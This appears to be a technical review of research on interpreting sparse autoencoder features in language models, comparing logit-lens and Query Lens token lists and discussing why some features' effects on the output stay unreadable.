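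A negative mean describes blocks that remove part of what they receive. This is realistic, because Patrawala and colleagues found this behaviour between neighbouring layers in several model families, including Gemma.

The measurements don't depend on the formula, and the full calculation had a higher relative variance at all four layers. A calculation can have a lower variance but a higher relative variance, because relative variance also takes the size of the result into account. In the ten-block example, the product has a much lower variance than the sum but a higher relative variance, 0.77 against 0.50. Ten blocks that each remove a fifth of their input leave an average of only $0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$ of the original, so even a small variance is large relative to the result.

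In the same example, the first-order version gets the sign wrong. It subtracts a fifth of the original vector ten times, ignoring what earlier blocks have already removed, and gets $1 - 10 \times 0.2 = -1$. A feature that the later layers almost erase would therefore appear to suppress the tokens it weakly promotes. The first-order scores for Gemma-3-1B suggest that such extreme cases are not typical in that model, but they could be more common in a model with stronger cancellation.

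### A stable average of different effects

An average effect can be stable even when the individual effects differ greatly, so high variance between contexts is compatible with the stability of GPT-2 Small's signatures, whose average overlap across text samples was between 0.83 and 0.89. By the calculation above, the error in the average at layer 7 of Gemma-3-1B would be at most about 9% of the average's length, despite a relative variance of 0.89.

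If a feature promoted words about rivers in half of all contexts and words about money in the other half, every large sample would give the same mixed list. The overlap between samples would be nearly perfect, but the list would describe no single context well. Lee and colleagues measured overlap only in GPT-2 Small and relative variance only in Gemma-3-1B, so how the two measures compare within one model is unclear.

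### Removing one feature in many contexts

Hoang and colleagues studied the effects in individual contexts instead of averaging them. They used three SAEs for the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features. One was a ReLU SAE, one was a Top-K SAE, and one was a Matryoshka SAE, which learns nested dictionaries of different sizes. For each feature, they used up to 64 contexts in which it was on and did the following in each:

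1. Reconstruct the stream vector at one position from all the active features, then reconstruct it again with the chosen feature set to zero.
2. Put each reconstruction in place of the original vector and run the rest of the model.
3. Subtract the logits of the run with the feature from those of the run without it.
4. Scale the difference to length one, so that only its direction matters.

Both runs use a reconstruction, so the SAE's error isn't mistaken for the feature's effect. The result is a set of directions, one for each context, in a space with one dimension per vocabulary token.

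A feature with the same effect everywhere would give a tight cloud. Hoang and colleagues counted a cloud as a single direction if the average cosine similarity between its members was at least 0.80 and one dimension accounted for nearly all of it. They also tested whether the feature raises a set of tokens in some contexts and lowers the same set in others, and whether the cloud splits into two to four tight groups. A looser pattern is a cloud in which a few directions, mixed in different proportions, can describe most of the variation.

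Hoang and colleagues applied these tests to two groups of features. One group, value-like features, carries fixed information, such as which country a city is in. To find these features, they used RAVEL, a benchmark that transfers part of the model's internal state from a prompt about one city to a prompt about another. For example, a transfer from a prompt about a Japanese city to one about Paris should make the model place Paris in Japan without changing its other facts about Paris.

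Pointer-like features contribute to an operation on whatever the prompt supplies. To count as pointer-like, a feature had to be active in at least 90% of the examples of one of four tasks: copying a word from a random sequence, matching trigger words to labels, completing invented rules such as "every storpist is a stopin", and translating single words. Translation is a mixed case because it also relies on vocabulary the model learned in training.

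Adding up the results for the three SAEs gives the following counts. They leave out value-like features with fewer than eight usable contexts.

| Pattern of effects | Value-like features | Pointer-like features |
|---|---|---|
| One direction | 25 | 3 |
| One direction, with both signs | 14 | 0 |
| Several separate directions | 12 | 0 |
| A few dimensions | 2,032 | 3 |
| Diffuse | 2,589 | 74 |
| No pattern supported | 5,960 | 159 |
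| Total | 10,632 | 239 |

Only 0.2% of value-like features and 1.3% of pointer-like features had effects along one direction. The groups differed more clearly in the share of features whose effects needed only a few dimensions, which was 19% for value-like features and about 1% for pointer-like ones. The value-like share was 14% for the ReLU SAE, 36% for Top-K and 30% for Matryoshka. The pointer-like total counts a feature once for each task it was selected for, so the number of distinct features is lower.

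Diffuse effects make sense for a feature that helps with copying. The feature should raise the logit of whichever word is being copied, such as "apple" in one context and "car" in another. Its role is the same in both contexts, but no fixed list of tokens can describe it.

Removing such features can still greatly reduce accuracy. When Hoang and colleagues removed the nine Top-K features they had selected for the label-matching task, accuracy on examples the model had answered correctly fell from 100% to 18.4%. Removing nine other features with similar activity left it at 93.6% on average. Some of the features also served more than one task. The overlap between the Top-K sets implies that four of the five features for copying were also among the nine for label matching.

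Only 12 features had effects that split cleanly into separate directions, so giving a feature's signature several lists, one for each kind of context, would probably work for few features. For the 2,032 features that needed a few dimensions, a set of lists might work better if it also included how the lists combine in each context.

### How far these counts apply to token lists

The threshold of 0.80 is strict if the goal is only to describe a feature. If pairs of effects had an average similarity of 0.6, each effect would have an average similarity of about 0.77 to the mean direction, and the top tokens of that mean might suit most contexts. Hoang and colleagues report which pattern each feature fits but not how similar its effects were, so their counts don't show how many features narrowly missed the threshold. More than half the features in each group fit no pattern, and it would be wrong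 to count these as diffuse just because they failed the test for a single direction.

The comparison also covers every logit, but a signature uses only the top 25. A feature could promote the same few tokens everywhere while its small effects on the rest of the vocabulary varied. Gao and colleagues subtracted the median logit change in their removal test, but Hoang and colleagues didn't, so a uniform shift in the logits could alter the similarities.

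Two aspects of the design make the contrast between the groups less certain. The method for finding value-like features selected 12,900 features from the ReLU SAE, about a fifth of the dictionary. With so many selected, many probably have little to do with a city's country. Also, the value-like features were active in prompts about cities, while most of the pointer-like ones were active in prompts made of random or invented words. More varied prompts could produce more varied effects even if the features were alike. Running both groups on the same mixture of ordinary text would be a fairer comparison.

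Still, the derivatives support the same conclusion. At layer 13 of Gemma-3-1B, about as deep as the layer that Hoang and colleagues studied, a relative variance of 0.71 corresponds to an average similarity of roughly 0.29. That is far below 0.80, though it comes from a different model and mostly from text where the features were off. For features in the middle layers of these models, a signature is better understood as an average tendency than as a prediction for a particular prompt.

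### Whether each layer reads its own part of a feature

A feature's effect could also depend on which later layer reads it. A decoder vector has hundreds of entries, and Lee and colleagues' Subspace Channel Hypothesis proposes that each layer responds only to the part of the vector that lies in that layer's own low-dimensional subspace, or channel.

To test it, they sampled 1,000 features from each source layer of GPT-2 Small and computed how each later layer responds to them. The response of layer $k$ to a feature is $J^k v$, where $J^k$ is that layer's Jacobian. For each of the 66 pairs of an earlier layer $l$ and a later layer $k$, they then trained a matrix to predict the responses from the decoder vectors:

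$$J^k v \approx W^{l\to k}\, v, \qquad W^{l\to k} = BA$$

The matrix $A$ reduces the 768 entries of $v$ to 64 numbers, and $B$ expands those numbers into a response with 768 entries. $W$ therefore has rank at most 64.

They compared the trained matrices by the overlap of their column spaces. If the columns of $Q_i$ are 64 perpendicular unit vectors that span the column space of $W_i$, the overlap is

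$$\frac{1}{64}\,\big\|Q_i^\top Q_j\big\|_F^2$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Identical subspaces score 1 and perpendicular ones score 0. Two random subspaces of this size would score $64/768 \approx 0.083$ on average.

Pairs of matrices had an average overlap of 0.567 when they shared a destination layer and 0.151 when they didn't. When Lee and colleagues shuffled the destination labels 10,000 times, at most one shuffle gave as large a gap. For a fixed source layer, the overlap also fell as the distance between destination layers grew. Lee and colleagues conclude that each layer reads features through its own channel, which stays much the same whichever layer the features come from.

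### Reading and writing

The row space of $W$, not its column space, describes what the layer reads. Since $Wv = B(Av)$, the matrix $A$ determines which parts of the feature $v$ affect the response, and the row space comes from $A$. The column space is spanned by the columns of $B$, which determine the directions the response can take, so it describes what the layer writes.

Two matrices can read perpendicular directions and still have identical column spaces, and so an overlap of 1. For example, suppose one matrix sends $(x, y)$ to $(x, 0)$ and another sends $(x, y)$ to $(y, 0)$. The first reads only $x$ and the second reads only $y$, but both write along the first coordinate.

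In an MLP block, the column space depends on the neurons' values, but a test of reading should examine their keys. As the paper defines the overlap, the results therefore show that a layer tends to write its responses in the same subspace, not that it reads features through one. The released code could still be measuring the row space if it stores the matrices in transposed form.

Even as a result about writing, the high overlap for a shared destination is partly a consequence of the test's design. The Jacobian $J^k$ describes how layer $k$ responds to a change in its input, and doesn't depend on which earlier layer made the change. If Lee and colleagues evaluated it on the same text for every source layer, the matrices with destination $k$ all approximate one matrix, fitted to different sets of features, so some agreement is inevitable. In that case, the lower overlap between destinations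 mainly shows that different layers have different Jacobians.

The test also assumes, rather than shows, that the channel is low-dimensional, because every trained matrix is limited to 64 dimensions. The matrices accounted for an average of 57% of the squared size of the responses on features left out of the training, and only 68% on the training features. If each response comes from one fixed Jacobian, a matrix without the 64-dimension limit could reproduce it exactly, so a substantial part of the response probably lies outside the proposed channel. Lee and colleagues tried only this limit, so it is still unclear how many dimensions a layer needs.

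Selective reading is still plausible. An attention head attends more strongly from one position to another when the first position's query vector has a larger inner product with the second's key vector. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) reports that this inner product is high when features in the queries and keys align in low-rank subspaces, and identifies such subspaces for semantic categories in language models. This is evidence about what attention heads read, but the paper doesn't cover MLP blocks or test SAE features.

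A simple next step would be to compare the row spaces of the matrices that Lee and colleagues trained. A stronger test would split each decoder vector into the part inside a layer's proposed channel and the part outside it, then feed each part to the layer separately. If the hypothesis is right, the part inside should produce nearly the whole response and the part outside almost none.

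## Features that stay unreadable under both methods

Some features get an incoherent token list from both the logit lens and Query Lens. Lee and colleagues report average ratings and selected examples, but not how many features got incoherent lists from both methods. There could be many, since on average only about half of a Query Lens list is on theme.

The margins of error allow a rough guess at how many features are unreadable with Query Lens. If Lee and colleagues computed the margins across individual features, the Query Lens ratings for GPT-2 Small's decoder vectors have a mean of 5.95 and a standard deviation of about 2.8. If the ratings were also normally distributed, about one feature in five would get a 3 or lower, which means that fewer than 40% of its tokens fit a theme. The same calculation gives about one in eight for Qwen-3-1.7B and one in four for the two Gemma models. Ratings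 from 0 to 10 probably don't follow a normal distribution closely. Some features that can't be read with Query Lens can be read with the logit lens, so fewer are unreadable under both methods.

An unreadable list can have several causes, and some of them have nothing to do with the quality of the lens.

### Features that redirect attention

A feature may have no tokens of its own because its main effect is on which positions an attention head reads. Liu and Deng looked for such features in the weights alone. A feature's decoder vector contributes to both the query vectors and the key vectors that a head compares. Liu and Deng normalise the decoder vector, then multiply it by the head's query matrix to get $q_i$ and by its key matrix to get $k_i$. The score between feature $i$ at the current position and feature $j$ at the position being read is

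$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}$$

where $d_{\text{head}}$ is the number of entries in each of these vectors. A softmax then converts the scores into shares of attention, as if every feature in the dictionary were competing for the attention of feature $i$. A feature is a "query specialist" if, in at least one head, ten features receive more than 95% of its attention. It is a "key hub" if, in at least one head, the ten features that attend to it most give it more than 25% of their attention on average.

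| Model | Query specialists | Key hubs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 39.5% | 2.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 53.8% | 6.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.8% | 0.9% |

These shares depend heavily on the method. Lowering the threshold from 95% to 50% raises the share of query specialists to 73% in Gemma-2-9B and 21% in Llama. Normalising a decoder vector by itself gives it the length of a whole stream vector, which probably makes attention look more concentrated than it would be in a real text. But competition among all 16,384 features in a Gemma dictionary is stricter than among the few hundred that might be active in a text.

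Liu and Deng then removed features from the running model, each on the text that activated it most. Removing a query specialist changed the attention pattern of the chosen head by a median KL divergence of 0.010 to 0.246, depending on the model and layer. The median for control features was never above 0.002. Removing key hubs typically changed the attention from later positions 9 to 37 times as much as removing their controls did.

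The controls were active at the same position and had decoder vectors of similar length, but the paper doesn't describe matching them on activation strength. The tested feature was at its peak, while its control may have been only weakly active, so removing the control could have changed the residual stream much less. The test also used the attention head in which the tested feature had scored highest. The results show that these features affect attention, but the ratios probably exaggerate how unusual the features are.

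By Liu and Deng's three criteria, about a quarter of Gemma-2 features have a coherent logit lens list. This figure depends largely on the thresholds, each of which is the median of one measure at a layer two-thirds of the way through the model. Setting them at the 25th percentile raises the share to about 50%, and setting them at the 75th lowers it to about 10%. A language model agreed with the labels about 91% of the time, but the test included only features that had passed all three criteria or failed all three.

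In most layers of Gemma-2, features without a coherent list had higher attention scores on average, although the two groups' scores overlapped a great deal. The pattern sometimes reversed in Llama's early layers, where features that recognise particular tokens had the higher scores. These results modestly support the attention explanation. They cover only lists from the logit lens, and some of the features without a coherent list might be readable with Query Lens.

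There is a reason to expect that it often can't. Suppose a head gives position $j$ a share $\alpha_j$ of its attention and reads the vector $o_j$ there, so that its output is $\bar o = \sum_j \alpha_j o_j$. If a feature raises the score of position $m$, the output changes at the rate

$$\alpha_m\,(o_m - \bar o)$$

If the head divides its attention equally between "Paris" and "Rome", raising the score of "Paris" changes the output in proportion to $0.25\,(o_{\text{Paris}} - o_{\text{Rome}})$. The feature then promotes the output from "Paris" over the output from "Rome". In another text it promotes other words, and the average over thousands of texts may favour none of them. Key hubs are also hard to read because they affect predictions at later positions, and the Query Lens score apparently leaves those effects out.

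### Features that change confidence

Some features mainly change how confident the model is, without favouring particular tokens. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) found examples among dense features, which they define as those active on more than 10% of tokens. They identified the ten directions in the final residual stream that have the least effect on the logits, then looked for features aligned with them. In an SAE at layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, 0.4% of features had more than a fifth of their encoder vector's length in these directions. These features mostly promoted tokens the model had rarely seen in training.

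Such a feature can still change the output through the final normalisation. Suppose the rest of the stream has length 3, and the feature adds a perpendicular vector of length 4 that the unembedding ignores. The stream now has length 5, and normalisation divides by this length, so every logit shrinks to three-fifths of its previous value and the order of the tokens stays the same. If token A's logit was 2 higher than token B's, the gap falls to 1.2, and A goes from 7.4 times as likely as B to 3.3 times.

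*Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) had already described individual neurons with this effect in the GPT-2 family and LLaMA2 7B. To test whether SAE features also have it, Sun and colleagues removed the information along each feature's direction and measured the change in the entropy of the model's prediction, which is low when the model is confident. Some of the features changed the entropy much more than randomly chosen ones, and feature 14325 had by far the largest effect. Holding the normalisation scale fixed made the effect much smaller. Other features in the group had almost no effect on entropy, so alignment with these directions isn't enough to identify a confidence feature.

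Neither token list can show this mechanism. Layer 25 is the last layer, so the two methods give the same list there, and the Query Lens formula leaves out the final normalisation. Including that step wouldn't help much, because its contribution is proportional to the model's existing logits with the sign reversed. The promoted tokens would be the ones with the lowest logits.

Features like these can explain only a small part of the problem. Judging by Sun and colleagues' percentages, dense features of every kind make up less than 1% of the layer 25 dictionary. They matter more than you would expect from this share, because they are active so often.

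Other dense features affect the output more broadly or carry information that doesn't correspond to any token. Some track the distance from the start of the text, the paragraph or the sentence. Others, which Sun and colleagues call alphabet latents, promote or suppress large groups of tokens with the same first letter. For feature 15287 at layer 25, 98 of the 100 most affected tokens start with R, including "RI", "rb", "RS" and "RR". The pattern is clear, but someone looking for a topic could easily dismiss the list as fragments.

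### Features that suppress tokens

When a feature mainly makes tokens less likely, the informative tokens are at the bottom of the ranking. If it lowers the logits of 100 related tokens by 1 and barely changes the others, the top 25 tokens are a nearly arbitrary choice from the rest of the vocabulary. Lee and colleagues' signatures and output score both use only promoted tokens, so a feature like this would look unreadable and score badly.

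Sun and colleagues' work on dense features suggests where to look for examples. Many dense features come in pairs with nearly opposite encoder vectors and nearly opposite decoder vectors. If one decoder vector is exactly $-v$, the scores for the pair in any context are

$$U^\top J(-v) = -\,U^\top J v$$

where $J$ carries the vector from the feature's layer to the end of the model. Each feature's bottom tokens are therefore its partner's top tokens. The same is true of the logit lens, where $J$ is the identity. If one feature in a pair has a readable list and the other doesn't, the second may simply suppress what the first promotes.

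Most features active on more than 30% of tokens had a partner that scored above 0.9, on a scale where 1 means both pairs of vectors are exactly opposite. But there is little evidence that suppression explains many unreadable lists among ordinary, sparse features. Bloom and Lin found that the most negative logit lens scores were usually uninterpretable too. They used only the direct effect, so the bottom of a Query Lens ranking could still be more informative. Checking the bottom of the ranking would require no new model runs, since the method already scores every token.

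### Meanings that need several tokens

A feature may represent something that no single token names. If the name spans several tokens, the list may contain only the first piece, as when the Jacobian lens gave "black" for "blackmail". If the feature represents a change of plan in an argument, there may be no suitable token.

In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue that ordinary SAEs favour surface details because they must reconstruct the activation at every token. The researchers also trained SAEs on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens and compared the results in Qwen3.5-9B-Base. For each SAE, they sampled 1,000 features and examined ten texts that strongly activated each one. A feature passed if at least six of the texts shared a concept that a simple rule, such as a fixed phrase or a punctuation pattern, couldn't explain.

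Only 17.2% of features from an ordinary SAE passed, compared with 34.8% of those from an SAE trained to reconstruct passage averages. The passage-level SAE also did better in a test on backtracking, where reasoning abandons one approach and tries another. After Wang and colleagues removed cue words such as "wait", it still detected 66% of cases, while two token-level SAEs detected less than 5%.

This is some evidence against the idea that lists are unreadable mainly because the features' meanings take several words to express. If most features in an ordinary SAE respond to surface details, single tokens should describe their triggers fairly well. However, a feature could fail the test because it follows a simple rule or because its texts have nothing in common, and the overall figure doesn't separate these cases. The test also covers only what activates a feature. A feature that fires on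 one fixed word could still have an effect on the output that takes several words to describe.

### Effects that depend on the text

Pointer-like features help the model copy or match whatever the prompt contains, so the tokens they promote change with each text. Sun and colleagues found dense features in the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B that may work similarly. Features 7541 and 2009 at layer 12 form an opposite pair. In one passage, the first was active on facts about a casino and the second on the search for a buyer. In another, one was active on healthcare and the other on a press conference.

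To test the effect of such pairs, Sun and colleagues gave the model a passage, steered towards one feature and generated a continuation. A language model then judged which feature's activating texts the continuation resembled more. For the 11 pairs on which steering worked best, the judge couldn't decide in 2% to 5% of cases when the comparison texts came from the same passage, and in 53% to 80% when they came from other passages.

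Part of this gap is unsurprising, because a continuation usually stays on the subject of its passage and so has more in common with texts taken from it. Stronger evidence is that, for several pairs, steering reliably moved the judge's choice towards the intended feature. Sun and colleagues conclude only that the features could be attaching to the current topic, because they can't rule out that each one represents a general, hard-to-name property.

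Such a feature would have a readable effect in each text, but the average of those effects would be unreadable. This is probably the most plausible explanation for many middle-layer features, given how much the effects in Gemma varied between texts. If it is correct, separate lists for individual texts should be coherent, which Lee and colleagues did not test.

### Faults in the dictionary

The SAE may also have failed to learn a clean unit. Liu and Deng discuss one possible cause, feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary spreads a concept over several features. In their simplest case, a direction $x$ becomes two decoder vectors, $\alpha x$ and $(1-\alpha)x$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They argue that each part then gets a weaker attention score and may miss the threshold.

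This kind of splitting can't explain an unreadable token list, because scaling a vector doesn't change its token ranking. Both parts have the same top 25 tokens as $x$. Splitting shouldn't lower the attention scores in Liu and Deng's method either, because they normalise each decoder vector before scoring it, which removes almost any difference in length. Their derivation leaves this step out. A decoder vector that combines pieces of many unrelated concepts would be more damaging. Its token scores would mix the scores of those concepts, and the top 25 tokens might show no theme.

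One way to look for such faults is to train a second SAE from a different random starting point. If a feature reflects real structure in the activations, a similar one should appear again. In a related experiment on dense features, Sun and colleagues removed the directions spanned by these features from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on the result. Almost no dense features appeared. When they removed the directions of an equal number of non-dense features instead, dense features still formed.

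Dense features therefore reflect something in the activations and not just an accident of training. The experiment doesn't show this for the many sparse features with unreadable lists. Even a feature that reappears in every SAE may have no role in the model's computation, since SAEs also find meaningful-looking features in networks with random weights.

### Telling the explanations apart

Before looking for a cause, a researcher should remove the feature on texts where it is active and check that the output changes. If it barely does, either list may be little more than noise. If the effect is clear, the next step is to recompute the Query Lens list on those texts, because the feature may be mostly off in the usual sample. If the list is still unreadable, each explanation suggests a different check:

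| Possible cause | Check | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| It redirects attention | Remove it, first normally and then with attention patterns held fixed | Most of its effect disappears when the patterns are fixed |
| It changes confidence | Remove it, first normally and then with the final normalisation scale held fixed | Entropy changes much less when the scale is fixed |
| It suppresses tokens | Read the 25 lowest-scoring tokens | They share a theme |
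| Its meaning needs several tokens | Read activating texts and steered continuations | They share an idea but few words |
| Its effect depends on the text | Compute a separate list for each activating text | The lists are coherent but differ |
| The SAE learned no clean unit | Train another SAE from a different starting point | No similar feature appears |

Checking the lowest-scoring tokens is the easiest place to start, and retraining takes by far the most compute. More than one explanation can be right. For example, a feature that redirects attention will often have different effects in different texts, so it could pass the checks for both explanations. A single failed match between two SAEs is weak evidence of a fault, because the second SAE may have split the same concept into different features.

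### Descriptions that don't use a token list

The effect of a feature can also be described by the other features it turns on. The Query Lens calculation needs only one change for this. Instead of multiplying the transported vector by the unembedding at the end of the model, one stops at a later layer $m$ and takes its inner product with the encoder vector $k_j$ of a feature there:

$$c_j = k_j^\top\left[\prod_{n=l+1}^{m}\big(I + J^n_M\big)\big(I + J^n_A\big)\right] v$$

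A high $c_j$ means the original feature pushes feature $j$ towards turning on. Later features can then be ranked by $c_j$ and described using the texts that activate them. This could help with a feature that contributes to an intermediate step but has no consistent effect on the next word. Averaging over contexts would still hide effects that vary with the text, and some later features may themselves be unreadable.

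Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, use a different measurement, describing a feature by the SAE features active in the text it produces. They steered Gemma-2-2B with a feature from layer 12 and generated 896 continuations of 32 tokens each. They fed this text back into the model and compared the average activations of all the SAE's features at the same layer with those for unsteered text.

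One feature fires on a month that follows a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it made the model write the digits of years and increased other features, including those for the number two, the last digit of a year and the space before a number. Chalnev, Siu and Conmy chose this example because it was unusually clear, but the largest increase, more than three times the next, was in a feature that is active on 45% of tokens and has no clear pattern. Dense features like this one can therefore dominate this kind of description too.

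Measuring one feature requires generating about 29,000 tokens, so measuring the full dictionary of 16,384 features takes about 470 million. To predict the effects of new vectors, Chalnev and colleagues measured the effects of 50,000 decoder vectors from a larger SAE and fitted one linear map from a steering vector to its effects. The map works for any direction at that layer, like the averaged matrix in the Jacobian lens. However, it is fitted to the effects of strong steering on full continuations, while the Jacobian lens uses derivatives.

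They also used the map to build vectors that turn on a chosen feature with few side effects. These vectors steered better than the feature's own decoder vector on eight of nine topics. For London, the score for staying on topic and coherent rose from 0.007 to 0.575 on a scale of 0 to 1. So a feature that detects a topic can have a decoder vector that is almost useless for producing text about it.

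Activating texts are still the most practical substitute when the output list is unreadable, since they can show phrases and situations that no single token describes. They work less well for confidence features, whose activations Sun and colleagues also found hard to interpret. A measured effect, such as how much the entropy changes when the feature is removed, describes these features better than a list of words. For a feature that tracks position, the useful description is its correlation with the distance from the last full stop or line break.
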